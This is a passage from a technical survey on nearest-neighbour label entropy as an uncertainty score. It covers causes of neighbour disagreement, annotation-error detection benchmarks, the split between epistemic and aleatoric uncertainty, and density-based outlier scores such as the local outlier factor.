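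With 100 neighbours these errors nearly vanish. The average score at a probability of 0.5 is 0.99 bits, and a 10 per cent minority is missing from the neighbours about once in 38,000 cases. But the neighbours now come from a wider area, where the class probabilities may be different. If ten examples form an evenly mixed pocket inside a large area of class A, a query point in the pocket scores 1 bit with *k* = 10. With *k* = 50, its neighbours split 45 to 5 and it scores 0.47. Increasing *k* therefore makes the estimate less noisy, but it also averages over a wider area and may misstate the uncertainty at the query point.

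### What makes neighbours disagree

The same 5:5 split can have several causes, which need different remedies. Only some of these causes fit the third step of the argument, and only some count as missing knowledge.

The classes may overlap, so that the same input can have either label. Two applicants with identical records may have different outcomes through luck, and both labels are correct. Ambiguity can also cause overlap, without any luck. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) gives the sentence "They were visiting relatives", where "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective and neither label is wrong. The sign of true overlap is that identical inputs keep different labels after someone has checked them, and the labels stay mixed however many examples are added.

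A sharp boundary between two pure classes can produce the same score. In Shahbazi and Asudeh's two-feature example, every point inside a circle belongs to one class and every point outside it belongs to the other. One query point lies in a dense area near the circle, and its ten nearest training examples include both classes. The conditional entropy there is zero, and a classifier whose boundary was exactly that circle would make no mistakes. The prediction is still doubtful, because a classifier trained on these examples can only approximate the boundary. High label entropy therefore means either that even the best possible classifier would often be wrong there or that a boundary passes nearby, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

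The arrangement of the neighbours can sometimes show whether they disagree because of a sharp boundary or because the classes overlap. At a sharp boundary, the two classes lie on opposite sides of the neighbourhood, whereas in an overlap they are mixed together. If ten points in a plane receive their labels by coin toss, a straight line can separate the classes in only 9 per cent of cases, so a clean separation suggests a boundary. This test fails as the number of features grows, because with nine or more, a flat surface can almost always separate ten points whatever their labels. A more dependable test is to gather more examples around the query point and recompute the entropy of the *k* nearest neighbours, which now lie closer. The entropy falls towards zero near a boundary, unless the query point lies exactly on it, and stays the same in an overlap. Lowering *k* without new data is a weaker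 substitute, since a smaller *k* lowers the entropy by itself.

Wrong labels can also create disagreement in an area that is really pure. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average label error rate of 3.4 per cent in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks. If training labels were wrong at that rate and at random, 29 per cent of query points in a pure area would have at least one wrong label among their ten neighbours, and so an entropy of 0.47 bits or more. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) corrected about 8 per cent of the name mentions in OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of annotated text. At that rate, the share of query points affected would be 57 per cent. Relabelling the ten neighbours shows whether wrong labels caused the disagreement, and it takes little work. Systematic errors are harder to notice, because if an annotator mislabels every input of a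 certain kind in the same way, the neighbours agree and the entropy is zero.

Klie and colleagues distinguish errors from inconsistencies, where more than one label is defensible and annotators labelled similar cases differently. In a well-known collection of news text, "Wimbledon" is labelled "location" in an article about Stefan Edberg and "miscellaneous" in the same article's headline. A second annotator may only reproduce such an inconsistency. A clearer annotation guideline removes it, but could not do so if the labels recorded chance events.

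A missing feature, such as the applicants' other debts, looks the same in the data as true overlap between the classes. If 30 per cent of the applicants in a region default, and they are exactly the ones with large debts elsewhere, the conditional entropy there is 0.88 bits until the bank records those debts, and zero afterwards. The bank can discover this only by adding the feature, and if the entropy doesn't fall, some other feature may still be missing.

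Neighbours may also disagree because the representation has discarded information that the original input contains. An embedding that places "the loan was approved" next to "the loan was not approved" will mix the two classes, although a reader can tell the sentences apart. A person can recognise this problem by reading the neighbours and finding them unlike each other, or by finding that a different embedding of the same texts gives neighbours whose labels agree.

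### Finding annotation errors

Wrong labels cause disagreement among neighbours, so the score can also be used to find them. A training example whose neighbours have high label entropy is flagged for a human to check.

The idea goes back to *Not a cute stroke* (Grivas, Alex and colleagues, 2020), which compared three programs that find mentions of strokes, tumours and similar findings in written brain scan reports. A neurologist and a radiologist had annotated the reports by correcting the output of an early version of one program, which used hand-written rules. 91 per cent of the finished rule-based program's findings matched these annotations, against 86 per cent for a program built on the language model BERT. But many of BERT's supposed errors were plausible, and some were mentions that the annotators may have missed or marked inconsistently. Grivas and colleagues therefore proposed using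 models such as BERT to detect inconsistent annotations.

Klie and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic score in nessie, their software package for finding annotation errors. The program embeds every example, finds its nearest neighbours (ten by default) and computes the entropy of their labels, using a softmax over the distances to give closer neighbours more weight. If the weights fall off as e^(−distance), as in the nearest-neighbour language models from which the method derives, a neighbour that is 0.69 units closer counts twice as much. Rescaling the embedding therefore changes this score, though it doesn't change plain label entropy.

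Klie and colleagues tested 18 methods for finding wrong labels on nine English data sets with known errors. They used average precision to score the methods that rank examples. This measure takes the share of wrong labels among the examples ranked so far, records it each time a wrong label appears, and averages the recorded shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of wrong labels in the data. The table compares neighbour entropy with "classification uncertainty", which ranks examples higher when a trained classifier gives their assigned label a lower probability.

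| Data set | Wrong labels | Neighbour entropy | Classification uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel queries) | 4.8% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 2.0% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| SST (film reviews) | 4.9% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| GUM (parts of speech) | 5.0% | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Plank (parts of speech in tweets) | 11.8% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Companies (details in user requests) | 23.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
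| Flights (same task) | 4.1% | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Forex (same task) | 7.8% | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names in news) | 4.8% | 0.12 | 0.17 |

On all nine data sets, neighbour entropy scores about 1.7 to 4 times higher than a random ranking but lower than classification uncertainty. Its harmonic mean over these data sets is 0.12, compared with 0.41 for classification uncertainty. The best ranking method reached 0.46, but it applied only to the three text classification sets (ATIS, IMDb and SST).

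Klie and colleagues blame the quality of the embeddings and the distances, which become hard to tell apart in spaces with many dimensions. A more basic reason is probably that the score does not use the label of the example being examined. A lone B among ten As scores zero, so the most obvious errors end up at the bottom of the ranking, while correctly labelled examples in a mixed area rise to the top. The gap is widest on GUM and ATIS, where the errors are random changes to single labels. The result for prediction margin, another method in the benchmark, supports this explanation. It uses the same kind of classifier output as classification uncertainty but not the assigned label, and its harmonic mean is only 0.08. A query point has no label yet, so this weakness does not affect the score's use in judging predictions.

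The score does better where the neighbours' labels really are mixed. Klie and colleagues sorted the 293 errors in CoNLL-2003 by how many methods found them. Most were inconsistencies, such as sports teams that annotators had labelled sometimes as locations and sometimes as organisations. Counting the top 10 per cent of each ranking as flagged, neighbour entropy found 44 per cent of the inconsistencies of medium difficulty and 14 per cent of the hard ones. Classification uncertainty found 36 per cent and none. For plain errors of medium difficulty, the result was 22 per cent against 94. Simply counting the labels that the same word or phrase receives found even more of the medium inconsistencies, 63 per cent. (One of the two scores that do this computes the entropy of those labels. Klie and colleagues call it "label entropy", but it involves no neighbours.)

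Other neighbour-based detectors compare an example's own label with those of its neighbours. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) introduced SimiFeat, which has two variants. The simpler one flags an example when the most frequent label among its neighbours differs from its own. The other ranks the examples within each class by how well their neighbours support their label, and estimates from the data how many to flag. In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), the ranking variant consistently beat the simpler one, but the method was sensitive to the choice of embedding and distance.

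The neighbourhood size, *k*, also matters. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) applies a majority vote among neighbours to 870,514 apps and notes that the choice of *k* changes which apps are flagged. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) sets *k* to the square root of the number of examples with the same label, so an example from a class of 10,000 has 100 neighbours and one from a class of 100 has ten. It scores each example by the share of neighbours whose label differs from its own. An example labelled B whose neighbours are all labelled A therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the label entropy among those neighbours is the lowest possible.

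*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) combines a vote among 15 neighbours with classifier confidence, an outlier score and other detectors. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025), the most reliable detector averages a classifier's probabilities over all of its training and measures how far the assigned label falls below the most probable other label. That benchmark covers only methods that draw on a classifier's training, so it does not show how a vote among neighbours would compare.

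## Is label entropy a measure of epistemic uncertainty?

The labels around a query point can disagree because the classes overlap or because a sharp boundary runs close by. More training examples of the same kind would remove the disagreement near a boundary, but not where the classes overlap. Label entropy can be the same in both cases, so it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Most methods that separate the two treat disagreement among neighbours as aleatoric. This is correct where training examples are dense and the classes overlap, but not near a sharp boundary.

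### What the usual definitions imply

Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute aleatoric uncertainty to the conditional probabilities of the classes at an input. Someone who knew these probabilities exactly would still not know the label. Label entropy estimates the entropy of these probabilities, so it appears to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic uncertainty that comes from a limited training set should instead be highest where there are few or no examples, whatever their labels.

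*Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) calls epistemic uncertainty "an unsupervised quantity", meaning that one has to estimate it without labels. The nearest-neighbour methods it describes average the distances from the query point to the *k* closest inputs. Label entropy uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distances. In the earlier example, points c and d are both far from all twelve training examples, but their label entropies are 0 and 1 bit.

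Epistemic uncertainty also depends on the number of labels, which label entropy ignores. Suppose that one bank finds ten past applicants similar to a new one, of whom five repaid and five defaulted. A second bank, with a larger archive, finds 100 who are just as similar, of whom 50 repaid and 50 defaulted. The label entropy is 1 bit for both. But if each bank starts with a uniform prior over the repayment probability, the 95 per cent credible interval is about 23 to 77 per cent at the first bank and 40 to 60 per cent at the second. With more records, the first bank could still find that such applicants usually repay.

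Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, put the objection in general terms. A single set of class probabilities comes from one hypothesis about the data, and since the other candidates have been discarded, it cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. That takes a second-order distribution, which says how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The banks' updated beliefs are an example. The most common way to split the uncertainty in such a distribution uses entropy three times:

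- total uncertainty is the entropy of the average class probabilities
- aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the possible class probabilities
- epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them.

Both banks have a total of 1 bit. The epistemic part is 0.058 bits at the first bank and 0.007 at the second.

Neighbours' labels can therefore supply information about epistemic uncertainty if the method also keeps track of how many neighbours there are. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (2019) treats the labels of a training example's *K* nearest neighbours as observations, estimates a second-order distribution from them, and trains a network to reproduce it. With a fixed *K*, however, every example has the same number of observations, and the same is true of a *k*-vicinity. If *k* is always 10, the standard deviation of the updated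 beliefs depends only on how the labels split, rising from 0.077 for 10:0 to 0.139 for 5:5. It therefore ranks query points in the same order as label entropy and adds no information. To reflect the amount of data, a method must let the number of neighbours vary or take their distances into account.

### Counting labels in a window

Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, let the number of neighbours vary. They use all the training examples within a fixed radius of each query point. The radius is the average distance from a training example to its *K*-th nearest neighbour, so a query point may have far more than *K* neighbours in a dense area and none in an empty one.

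Suppose there are two classes, and the window contains *p* positive and *n* negative examples. Let θ be the unknown probability of the positive class, which the method assumes to be the same throughout the window. The value that fits the counts best is θ̂ = *p*/(*p* + *n*), and the relative likelihood of any other value is

*L*(θ) = θ^*p* (1 − θ)^*n* / [θ̂^*p* (1 − θ̂)^*n*]

The support for each class is then

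π₁ = max over θ of min[*L*(θ), 2θ − 1]

π₀ = max over θ of min[*L*(θ), 1 − 2θ]

The positive class has strong support only if some value of θ both fits the counts well and clearly favours that class. For a 5:5 split, a probability of 0.70 still has a relative likelihood of 0.41, and 2θ − 1 is also 0.41 there, so π₁ is 0.41. By symmetry, so is π₀. The two scores are

*u*ₑ = min(π₁, π₀) and *u*ₐ = 1 − max(π₁, π₀)

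Epistemic uncertainty, *u*ₑ, is high if the data leave both classes plausible. Aleatoric uncertainty, *u*ₐ, is high if every plausible θ is close to one half, so that the data support neither class.

| Labels in the window | Label entropy (bits) | Standard deviation, uniform prior | Epistemic score | Aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 | undefined | 0.289 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 : 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.33 | 0 |
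| 10 : 0 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 : 1 | 1 | 0.224 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 5 : 5 | 1 | 0.139 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 7 : 3 | 0.88 | 0.131 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 50 : 50 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Label entropy is 1 bit for all three even splits, while the epistemic score falls from 0.62 to 0.18 as the number of labels increases. The epistemic score also differs between a single neighbour and ten unanimous ones.

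If the epistemic score measures missing knowledge, it should show where new labels are most useful. Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, tested this on ten data sets with two classes. They trained a classifier on 10 per cent of the data, chose points to label in batches from a pool containing another 80 per cent, and measured accuracy on the remaining 10 per cent after each batch. For one of the classifiers, which predicts from the class proportions in the window around each point, choosing by entropy means labelling the point whose window has the most even mix of classes. This is close to using label entropy.

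With this classifier, label requests chosen by the epistemic score gave the highest accuracy and those chosen by the aleatoric score the lowest, with entropy and random choice in between. The epistemic score's advantage over entropy was modest but consistent, and it was greater for decision trees. For logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line or flat surface, all three scores performed about equally well. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such a boundary settles early, after which all three scores select points close to it. They also caution that epistemic scores are often high in sparse areas, where few future inputs will fall, so a new label there may do little for overall accuracy.

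These results are evidence against treating label entropy as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If entropy mainly measured uncertainty that more labels could reduce, using it to choose which labels to request should have worked about as well as using the epistemic score.

### Evidential nearest neighbours

Another approach keeps *k* fixed and weakens each neighbour's evidence with distance. Denœux introduced this evidential nearest-neighbour method in 1995 as a classifier, and Hoarau and others used it in 2024 to measure the two kinds of uncertainty. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, give the formulas. A neighbour of class *y* at distance *d* contributes a belief of

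*m*({*y*}) = α e^(−γ*d*²)

to its own class. The remaining 1 − *m*({*y*}) goes to the set of all classes, which stands for "it could be any of them". The usual α is 0.8, and γ is the inverse of the average distance between training examples.

Dempster's rule then combines the neighbours' beliefs. It multiplies them, assigns each product to the classes that the combined sets have in common, and rescales the result to remove contradictions. With two classes, let *a* be 1 minus the product of (1 − *m*) over the neighbours of class A, and *b* the same for class B. The combined beliefs are

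*m*(A) = *a*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*)

*m*(B) = *b*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *ab*)

*m*(A or B) = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*)

Epistemic uncertainty is the "non-specificity", Σ *m*(*S*) log₂|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of classes in the set *S*. A set with a single class adds nothing, so with two classes the non-specificity is *m*(A or B), the undecided belief. Aleatoric uncertainty is the "discord", −Σ *m*(*S*) log₂ BetP(*S*), where BetP is the probability obtained by dividing the belief in each set equally among its classes.

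For the four query points on the plane, with *k* = 4 and the usual settings, the scores are:

| Query point | Label entropy (bits) | Non-specificity (epistemic) | Discord (aleatoric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, among examples of class A | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b, between the classes | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| c, far away, neighbours agree | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| d, far away, neighbours split | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

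Discord nearly equals label entropy at a, b and c. At d, label entropy is at its maximum but discord is zero, because four neighbours at a distance of 5 provide almost no evidence.

Distances can also matter near the data. In *Evidential Nearest Neighbours in Active Learning*, Zhu, Martin and colleagues (2021) work through a query point with five neighbours, two from one class at distances of 0.22 and 0.27 and three from another at 0.62 to 0.77. The label entropy is 0.97 bits. The combined belief is 0.81 for the class of the two close neighbours, 0.05 for the other class, and 0.14 undecided, and the discord of these beliefs is only 0.30 bits. Zhu and colleagues use a slightly different formula, with α = 0.95 and the plain distance instead of its square. The choice of γ matters more, because it determines how far away a neighbour has to be before disagreement counts as ignorance.

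### Splitting the probability of an error

In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) split the probability that a prediction is wrong at a given input into two parts. They call the Bayes error aleatoric uncertainty and the classifier's error beyond that epistemic uncertainty.

Let η be the true probability of class 1 at the query point. The method estimates it with a weighted vote,

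η̂ = Σ *K*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ / Σ *K*(*x* − *x*ᵢ)

where *y*ᵢ is 1 or 0 and *K* is a kernel, a weight that falls with distance, usually along a bell curve. The extra error is at most 2|η̂ − η|. With enough data, η̂ − η is approximately normally distributed with variance

τ² = *c* η(1 − η) / (*N f*)

where *N* is the number of training examples, *f* their density at the query point and *c* a constant that depends on the kernel. Taking the expected size of this deviation gives

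aleatoric = min(η, 1 − η) and epistemic = 2√(2/π) τ

The program replaces η and *f* with estimates, and to save time it sums over only the nearest neighbours.

If the kernel gives equal weight to everything inside a window of *m* examples, τ² becomes η(1 − η)/*m*, the variance of a proportion. The first bank's 5:5 split then has an aleatoric score of 0.5 and an epistemic score of 0.25. The second bank's 50:50 split has the same aleatoric score, but an epistemic score of 0.08. The epistemic score is only an upper bound, and it is loosest for even splits, because if η really is one half, every prediction is wrong half of the time and no better classifier exists.

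A more serious problem is that the epistemic score is zero whenever all the neighbours in the sum have the same label, however distant they are. The estimate of η is then 0 or 1, which makes the factor η(1 − η) zero. With four neighbours, the algorithm as published would rate point c as perfectly certain. Summing over all the training examples prevents an exact zero, because each class then keeps at least a tiny share of the weight.

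### Where more data removes the disagreement

The case for calling label entropy epistemic depends on sharp boundaries between classes. Suppose that *n* training examples are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, with those below 0 in class A and those above 0 in class B. The ten nearest neighbours of a query point cover a stretch of about 20/*n* centred on the point, so their labels are mixed only if the point lies within about 10/*n* of the boundary. For *k* neighbours, the share of query points with mixed labels is about *k*/*n*. With *k* = 10, it is 10 per cent for 100 examples and 0.1 per cent for 10,000.

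The disagreement came entirely from not knowing where the boundary was, and adding examples removed nearly all of it, so it is epistemic by Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition.

If a random 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, the conditional entropy is 0.72 bits everywhere, however many examples there are. Away from the boundary, label entropy with ten neighbours averages about 0.64 bits, because small samples bias it downwards, and going from 100 to 10,000 examples does not lower it. It approaches 0.72 bits if *k* grows with the number of examples.

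The methods that separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty give misleading scores at a sharp boundary. Point b lies halfway between six examples of class A on its left and six of class B on its right, which suggests a clean boundary, yet the evidential method gives it a discord of 0.97 and a non-specificity of 0.03. Similarly, the method of Nguyen and colleagues gives an aleatoric score of 0.82 to a window with 50 examples on each side of a boundary. Their formula assumes one class probability for the whole window, so it cannot distinguish two pure halves from a thorough mixture. A low epistemic score therefore means that the class proportions in this neighbourhood are well known, but a smaller neighbourhood might have very different proportions.

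The earlier test of adding examples around the query point is more direct, because it checks whether the disagreement is reducible. To run this test on a whole data set without new labels, one can compute the average label entropy with a random quarter of the training examples, then half, then all, keeping *k* the same. In the example with the sharp boundary, the average is about 0.07 bits for 100 examples and halves each time the number of examples doubles. When labels are flipped at random, the average soon levels off at an estimate of the aleatoric part, which is slightly too low because of the bias.

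The test can mislead when there are many features. If the data are spread evenly in *d* dimensions, the *k*-vicinity radius shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*). Having a hundred times as many examples reduces the radius by 90 per cent in two dimensions, but by only 37 per cent in ten. The strip of mixed labels along a sharp boundary shrinks just as slowly, so the disagreement may look permanent even though unlimited data would remove it. A bank with twenty features per applicant might never collect enough records to tell whether the disagreement is permanent.

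### Another feature instead of more examples

Adding a feature can also remove disagreement that more examples would not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a drawing of two overlapping classes that a second feature separates. Hoarau and colleagues tested this on real data, and argue that aleatoric uncertainty, usually described as irreducible, can be reduced if a system can request a new kind of measurement.

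Their program first computes a prediction set, a list of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability on average. If the set contains one class, the program accepts the prediction. Otherwise it compares the two uncertainty scores. If the epistemic score is at least as high as the aleatoric one, it labels more training examples, and if not, it requests another type of data about the case. For insects, these types were a photograph, the place of capture and a DNA sequence. For hospital patients, they were a basic record (such as age, weight and blood pressure), laboratory tests and cultures of bacteria.

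At the end of training, the evidential nearest-neighbour method rejected these numbers of predictions, grouped by the larger of the two scores:

| Data used | Rejected as epistemic | Rejected as aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| Insects: photograph | 41 | 3,672 |
| Insects: photograph and place | 2 | 3,133 |
| Insects: DNA alone | 2 | 591 |
| Patients: basic record | 7 | 11,918 |
| Patients: record and laboratory tests | 31 | 9,621 |
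| Patients: record, tests and cultures | 201 | 8,157 |

The insect test set had 4,000 cases and the patient test set had about 18,000. New types of data greatly reduced the aleatoric rejections, which this method makes when the neighbours' labels disagree. The largest drop came with a model that used DNA instead of the photographs and places, so it doesn't show the effect of adding a feature alone. Among the patients, the epistemic rejections rose from 7 to 201 as the number of features grew. This fits Hüllermeier and Waegeman's point that extra features can separate the classes but also increase the need for data.

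Whether a type of data helps depends on the diagnosis. With a different method, an ensemble of neural networks, adding cultures raised the share of *E. coli* infections recognised from 2 to 40 per cent, but the share for high blood pressure fell from 30 to 27 per cent. Hoarau and colleagues also prove that adding a type of data can never raise the conditional entropy of the label on average over all cases. For an individual patient, though, a surprising test result can make the diagnosis less certain.

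These experiments show that the disagreement is reducible, but that alone does not make it epistemic. Sale and colleagues hold the features fixed, so they list omitted variables among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty, alongside chance and measurement error. If every uncertainty that some conceivable measurement could remove counted as epistemic, little besides true physical randomness would remain aleatoric, and a bank could no longer use the distinction to decide whether to collect more loan records or ask its applicants another question.

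### Doubts about the division itself

The entropy split described above assumes that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. *Robustness quantification* (2025) points out this assumption in a common version of the method, which draws random samples with replacement from the training data and trains a classifier on each. Epistemic uncertainty is then the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

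The subtraction can give odd results. Suppose that the bank has no records and considers every repayment probability equally plausible. The split then assigns 0.72 bits to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 to epistemic, even though the bank knows nothing about the true probability. The aleatoric part is large because it is the average entropy over all possible repayment probabilities, and many of these are close to one half, where entropy is high. Sale and colleagues report that Wimmer and others criticised the entropy split in 2023 for lacking properties one would expect. One of these is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when every set of class probabilities is equally plausible, although Sale and colleagues note that this requirement is controversial.

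Epistemic uncertainty is also expected to stay the same if the spread of the plausible probabilities does not change. For small spreads, Hoarau and colleagues show that the epistemic part is approximately half the sum of each class's variance divided by its probability. With two classes, the same spread therefore counts nearly three times as much around a probability of 0.1 as around 0.5. Sale and colleagues propose using the variances themselves, which removes this effect.

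The choice between these measures can change what a user is told to do. Hoarau and colleagues applied both to Bayesian neural networks trained on insect photographs and locations. The entropy split classed 1,093 rejections as epistemic and 2,568 as aleatoric, while the variance split classed 21 as epistemic and 3,651 as aleatoric. A biologist would label many more insects if guided by the entropy split, but would almost always sequence DNA if guided by the variances. With ensembles of ordinary networks, the two measures gave almost the same numbers. Since changing only the formula can move so many rejections from one kind to the other, one should be wary of calling a score as simple as label entropy either epistemic or aleatoric.

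### Who calls the score epistemic

Papernot and McDaniel use the term "epistemic uncertainty" for their neighbour-based method, which does not compute an entropy. Kavya, Christopher and Panda, in *Nearest Neighbours and XAI Based Approach for Soft Labelling* (2023), come closer to label entropy. They open with the difficulty of assigning a single label under "epistemic uncertainty". To address it, they replace each training example's label with the class proportions among its neighbours, at least half of which must share the example's original label. They do not compute an entropy from these proportions either.

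Kavya and colleagues' results fit the term "epistemic" poorly. On artificial data with two classes, accuracy did not clearly improve as the number of examples rose from 250 to 7,000. It was 82 per cent at both ends and varied between 73 and 94 per cent in between. Moving the classes apart raised accuracy from 68.5 to 96 per cent. Kavya and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the overlap between classes, which is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. More data did help on a set of breast cancer records, where accuracy rose from 90 to 98 per cent as the training share grew from 10 to 90 per cent.

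The disagreement over names is partly about whose knowledge is missing. Zhu and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as depending on the knowledge of the "oracle", the person who supplies the labels, for example when telling two species of bird apart. If the flipped labels on the line were an annotator's mistakes, a better annotator could correct them, so on this view the 0.72 bits would be epistemic, although they would be aleatoric for a program that has to learn from that annotator.

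Shahbazi and Asudeh define their score without using the terms "aleatoric" or "epistemic". They call what it measures "lack of certainty" and pair it with "lack of representation", their name for lack of support. This pair does not match aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in their artificial data sets, where a shape drawn on the plane determines the label, as in their example with the circle. Every mixed neighbourhood there lies near a sharp boundary, so unlimited data would remove the disagreement between neighbours. Much of the disagreement would probably remain in their loan and census records, where people with similar entries can have different outcomes. "Lack of certainty" covers both cases, so it is a safer name for label entropy than "epistemic uncertainty" unless someone has shown that more data would lower the entropy.

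## How do density-based outlier scores find where a model lacks support?

When a query point lacks support, the classifier still returns a class, but only by extending a pattern it learned elsewhere, and the data don't show whether the pattern continues that far. In Shahbazi and Asudeh's two-feature example, the classifier is wrong about one query point far from the training data but right about another, which they attribute to luck. Outlier scores detect such points from the positions of the training examples.

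*Unified Uncertainty Calibration* splits the probability density of an input *x* and its label *y* into two factors, *p*(*y*|*x*) and *p*(*x*). The first gives the probability of each class for that input and corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The second describes how common such inputs are and corresponds to epistemic uncertainty. For a classifier trained to tell cows from camels, a photograph too blurry to show which animal it contains raises aleatoric uncertainty, while a photograph of a screwdriver raises epistemic uncertainty. Label entropy estimates the entropy of *p*(*y*|*x*). Outlier scores are used in place of *p*(*x*) because estimating the whole density of the inputs is neither feasible nor necessary in practice.

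### The k-vicinity radius

The simplest outlier score is the *k*-vicinity radius, ρ. It gives an estimate of the density at the query point:

density ≈ *k* / (*n V* ρ^*d*)

Here *k*/*n* is the share of the training examples inside the ball, and *V*ρ^*d* is the ball's volume in *d* dimensions (*V* is π in two dimensions). Since *k*, *n* and *d* are the same for every query point, a larger radius always means a lower estimated density, but the size of the drop depends on the number of features. Doubling the radius divides the density by 4 with two features and by about a million with twenty. With twenty features, a tenfold drop in density increases the radius by only 12 per cent, so a point in a very sparse area can have a radius that looks nearly normal.

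The data coverage method applies a fixed limit to the radius, counting a query point as covered if enough training examples lie within that distance. Shahbazi and Asudeh tried it with a minimum of 50 examples and a distance of 0.08. They object that one of two almost identical query points may get no warning while the other gets the full warning.

They prefer a gradual score, P_o, the probability that the query point is an outlier. It comes from the radius by the same ranking among the training examples that turns label entropy into P_u. The reasoning is that few training examples are outliers themselves, so a radius larger than nearly all of theirs is suspicious. In their example with ten training examples and *k* = 2, nine of the examples have a smaller radius than the query point's 0.286, so the rank is 0.9. With an expected outlier share of 20 per cent (μ = 0.8) and σ = 0.1,

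P_o = Φ((0.9 − 0.8)/0.1) = Φ(1) = 0.84

This result depends heavily on the expected share. With the 10 per cent that Shahbazi and Asudeh use by default in their experiments, the same query point would get Φ(0) = 0.5. The area around the point is also not especially empty. Its estimated density is 2/(10 × π × 0.286²) = 0.78, while ten examples spread evenly over a unit square would have a density of 1. The point ranks high because most of the training examples have closer neighbours than it does.

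The ranking also doesn't show how far away a point is. In the earlier example with twelve training examples on a line and *k* = 4, the examples' own radii run from 0.4 in the middle to 0.8 at the two ends, where all the neighbours lie on one side. Query points a and b have a radius of 0.3 and a P_o of almost zero. Points c and d, with radii of 4.4 and 5.01, get 0.84, the highest value the defaults allow. But a query point at (2.5, 0), only 0.3 beyond the last example, also gets 0.84, even though its radius of 0.9 is much smaller than theirs.

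### The local outlier factor

A single limit on the radius ignores that some parts of the data set may be naturally sparser than others. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, therefore compare the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. They wanted to find unusual records in a database, such as signs of fraud. The method also works for a new query point if one computes the training examples' values without including that point.

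The local outlier factor, or LOF, takes four steps:

1. The *k*-distance of a point is the distance to its *k*-th nearest training example, which for a query point is the *k*-vicinity radius.
2. The reachability distance from a point *p* to a neighbour *o* is the larger of two numbers, the actual distance between them and the *k*-distance of *o*.
3. The local reachability density of *p* is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from *p* to its *k* nearest neighbours.
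4. The LOF of *p* is the average local reachability density of its neighbours, divided by that of *p*.

The second step reduces the effect of chance. Without it, a point that happened to lie very close to a few training examples would appear to be in an extremely dense area. If several examples tie for *k*-th place, Breunig and colleagues count them all as neighbours, so the result does not depend on the order an index stores them in.

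For query point c at (6, 0), the four nearest examples are 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 away. These distances are all larger than the neighbours' own *k*-distances, which are at most 0.8, so they are also the reachability distances. Their average is 4.1, and the local reachability density is 1/4.1 = 0.24. The four neighbours have densities of 1.67, 1.82, 1.82 and 2.22, with an average of 1.88. The LOF is therefore 1.88 × 4.1 = 7.7. The same steps give the other three values:

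| Query point | *k*-vicinity radius | Local reachability density | Neighbours' average density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.88 | 1.03 |
| b, (1.1, 0) | 0.3 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| c, (6, 0) | 4.4 | 0.24 | 1.88 | 7.7 |
| d, (1.1, 5) | 5.01 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 12.5 |

A LOF near 1 means the point lies in an area about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings. A higher value means the point is more isolated than its neighbours. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside any cluster with similar reachability distances have a LOF near 1.

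Point d has a much higher LOF than c, although its radius is only 14 per cent larger. This is because d's neighbours are in the middle of the line, where examples have close neighbours on both sides, while c's are at the end. Among points far from the data, differences in LOF can therefore reflect which examples are nearest, as well as how far away they are.

No single cut-off for LOF suits every data set. Breunig and colleagues computed it for ice hockey players from their points scored, penalty minutes and plus-minus statistics. The most unusual player, Vladimir Konstantinov, had a LOF of 2.4. In a collection of television images, each described by 64 numbers for its colours, outliers had LOFs as high as 7.

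If an example has at least *k* exact copies in the training data, its average reachability distance can be zero and its density infinite. This can easily happen with loan records that contain only a few coarse categories. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues suggest requiring *k* neighbours at different positions.

### A dense group beside a sparse one

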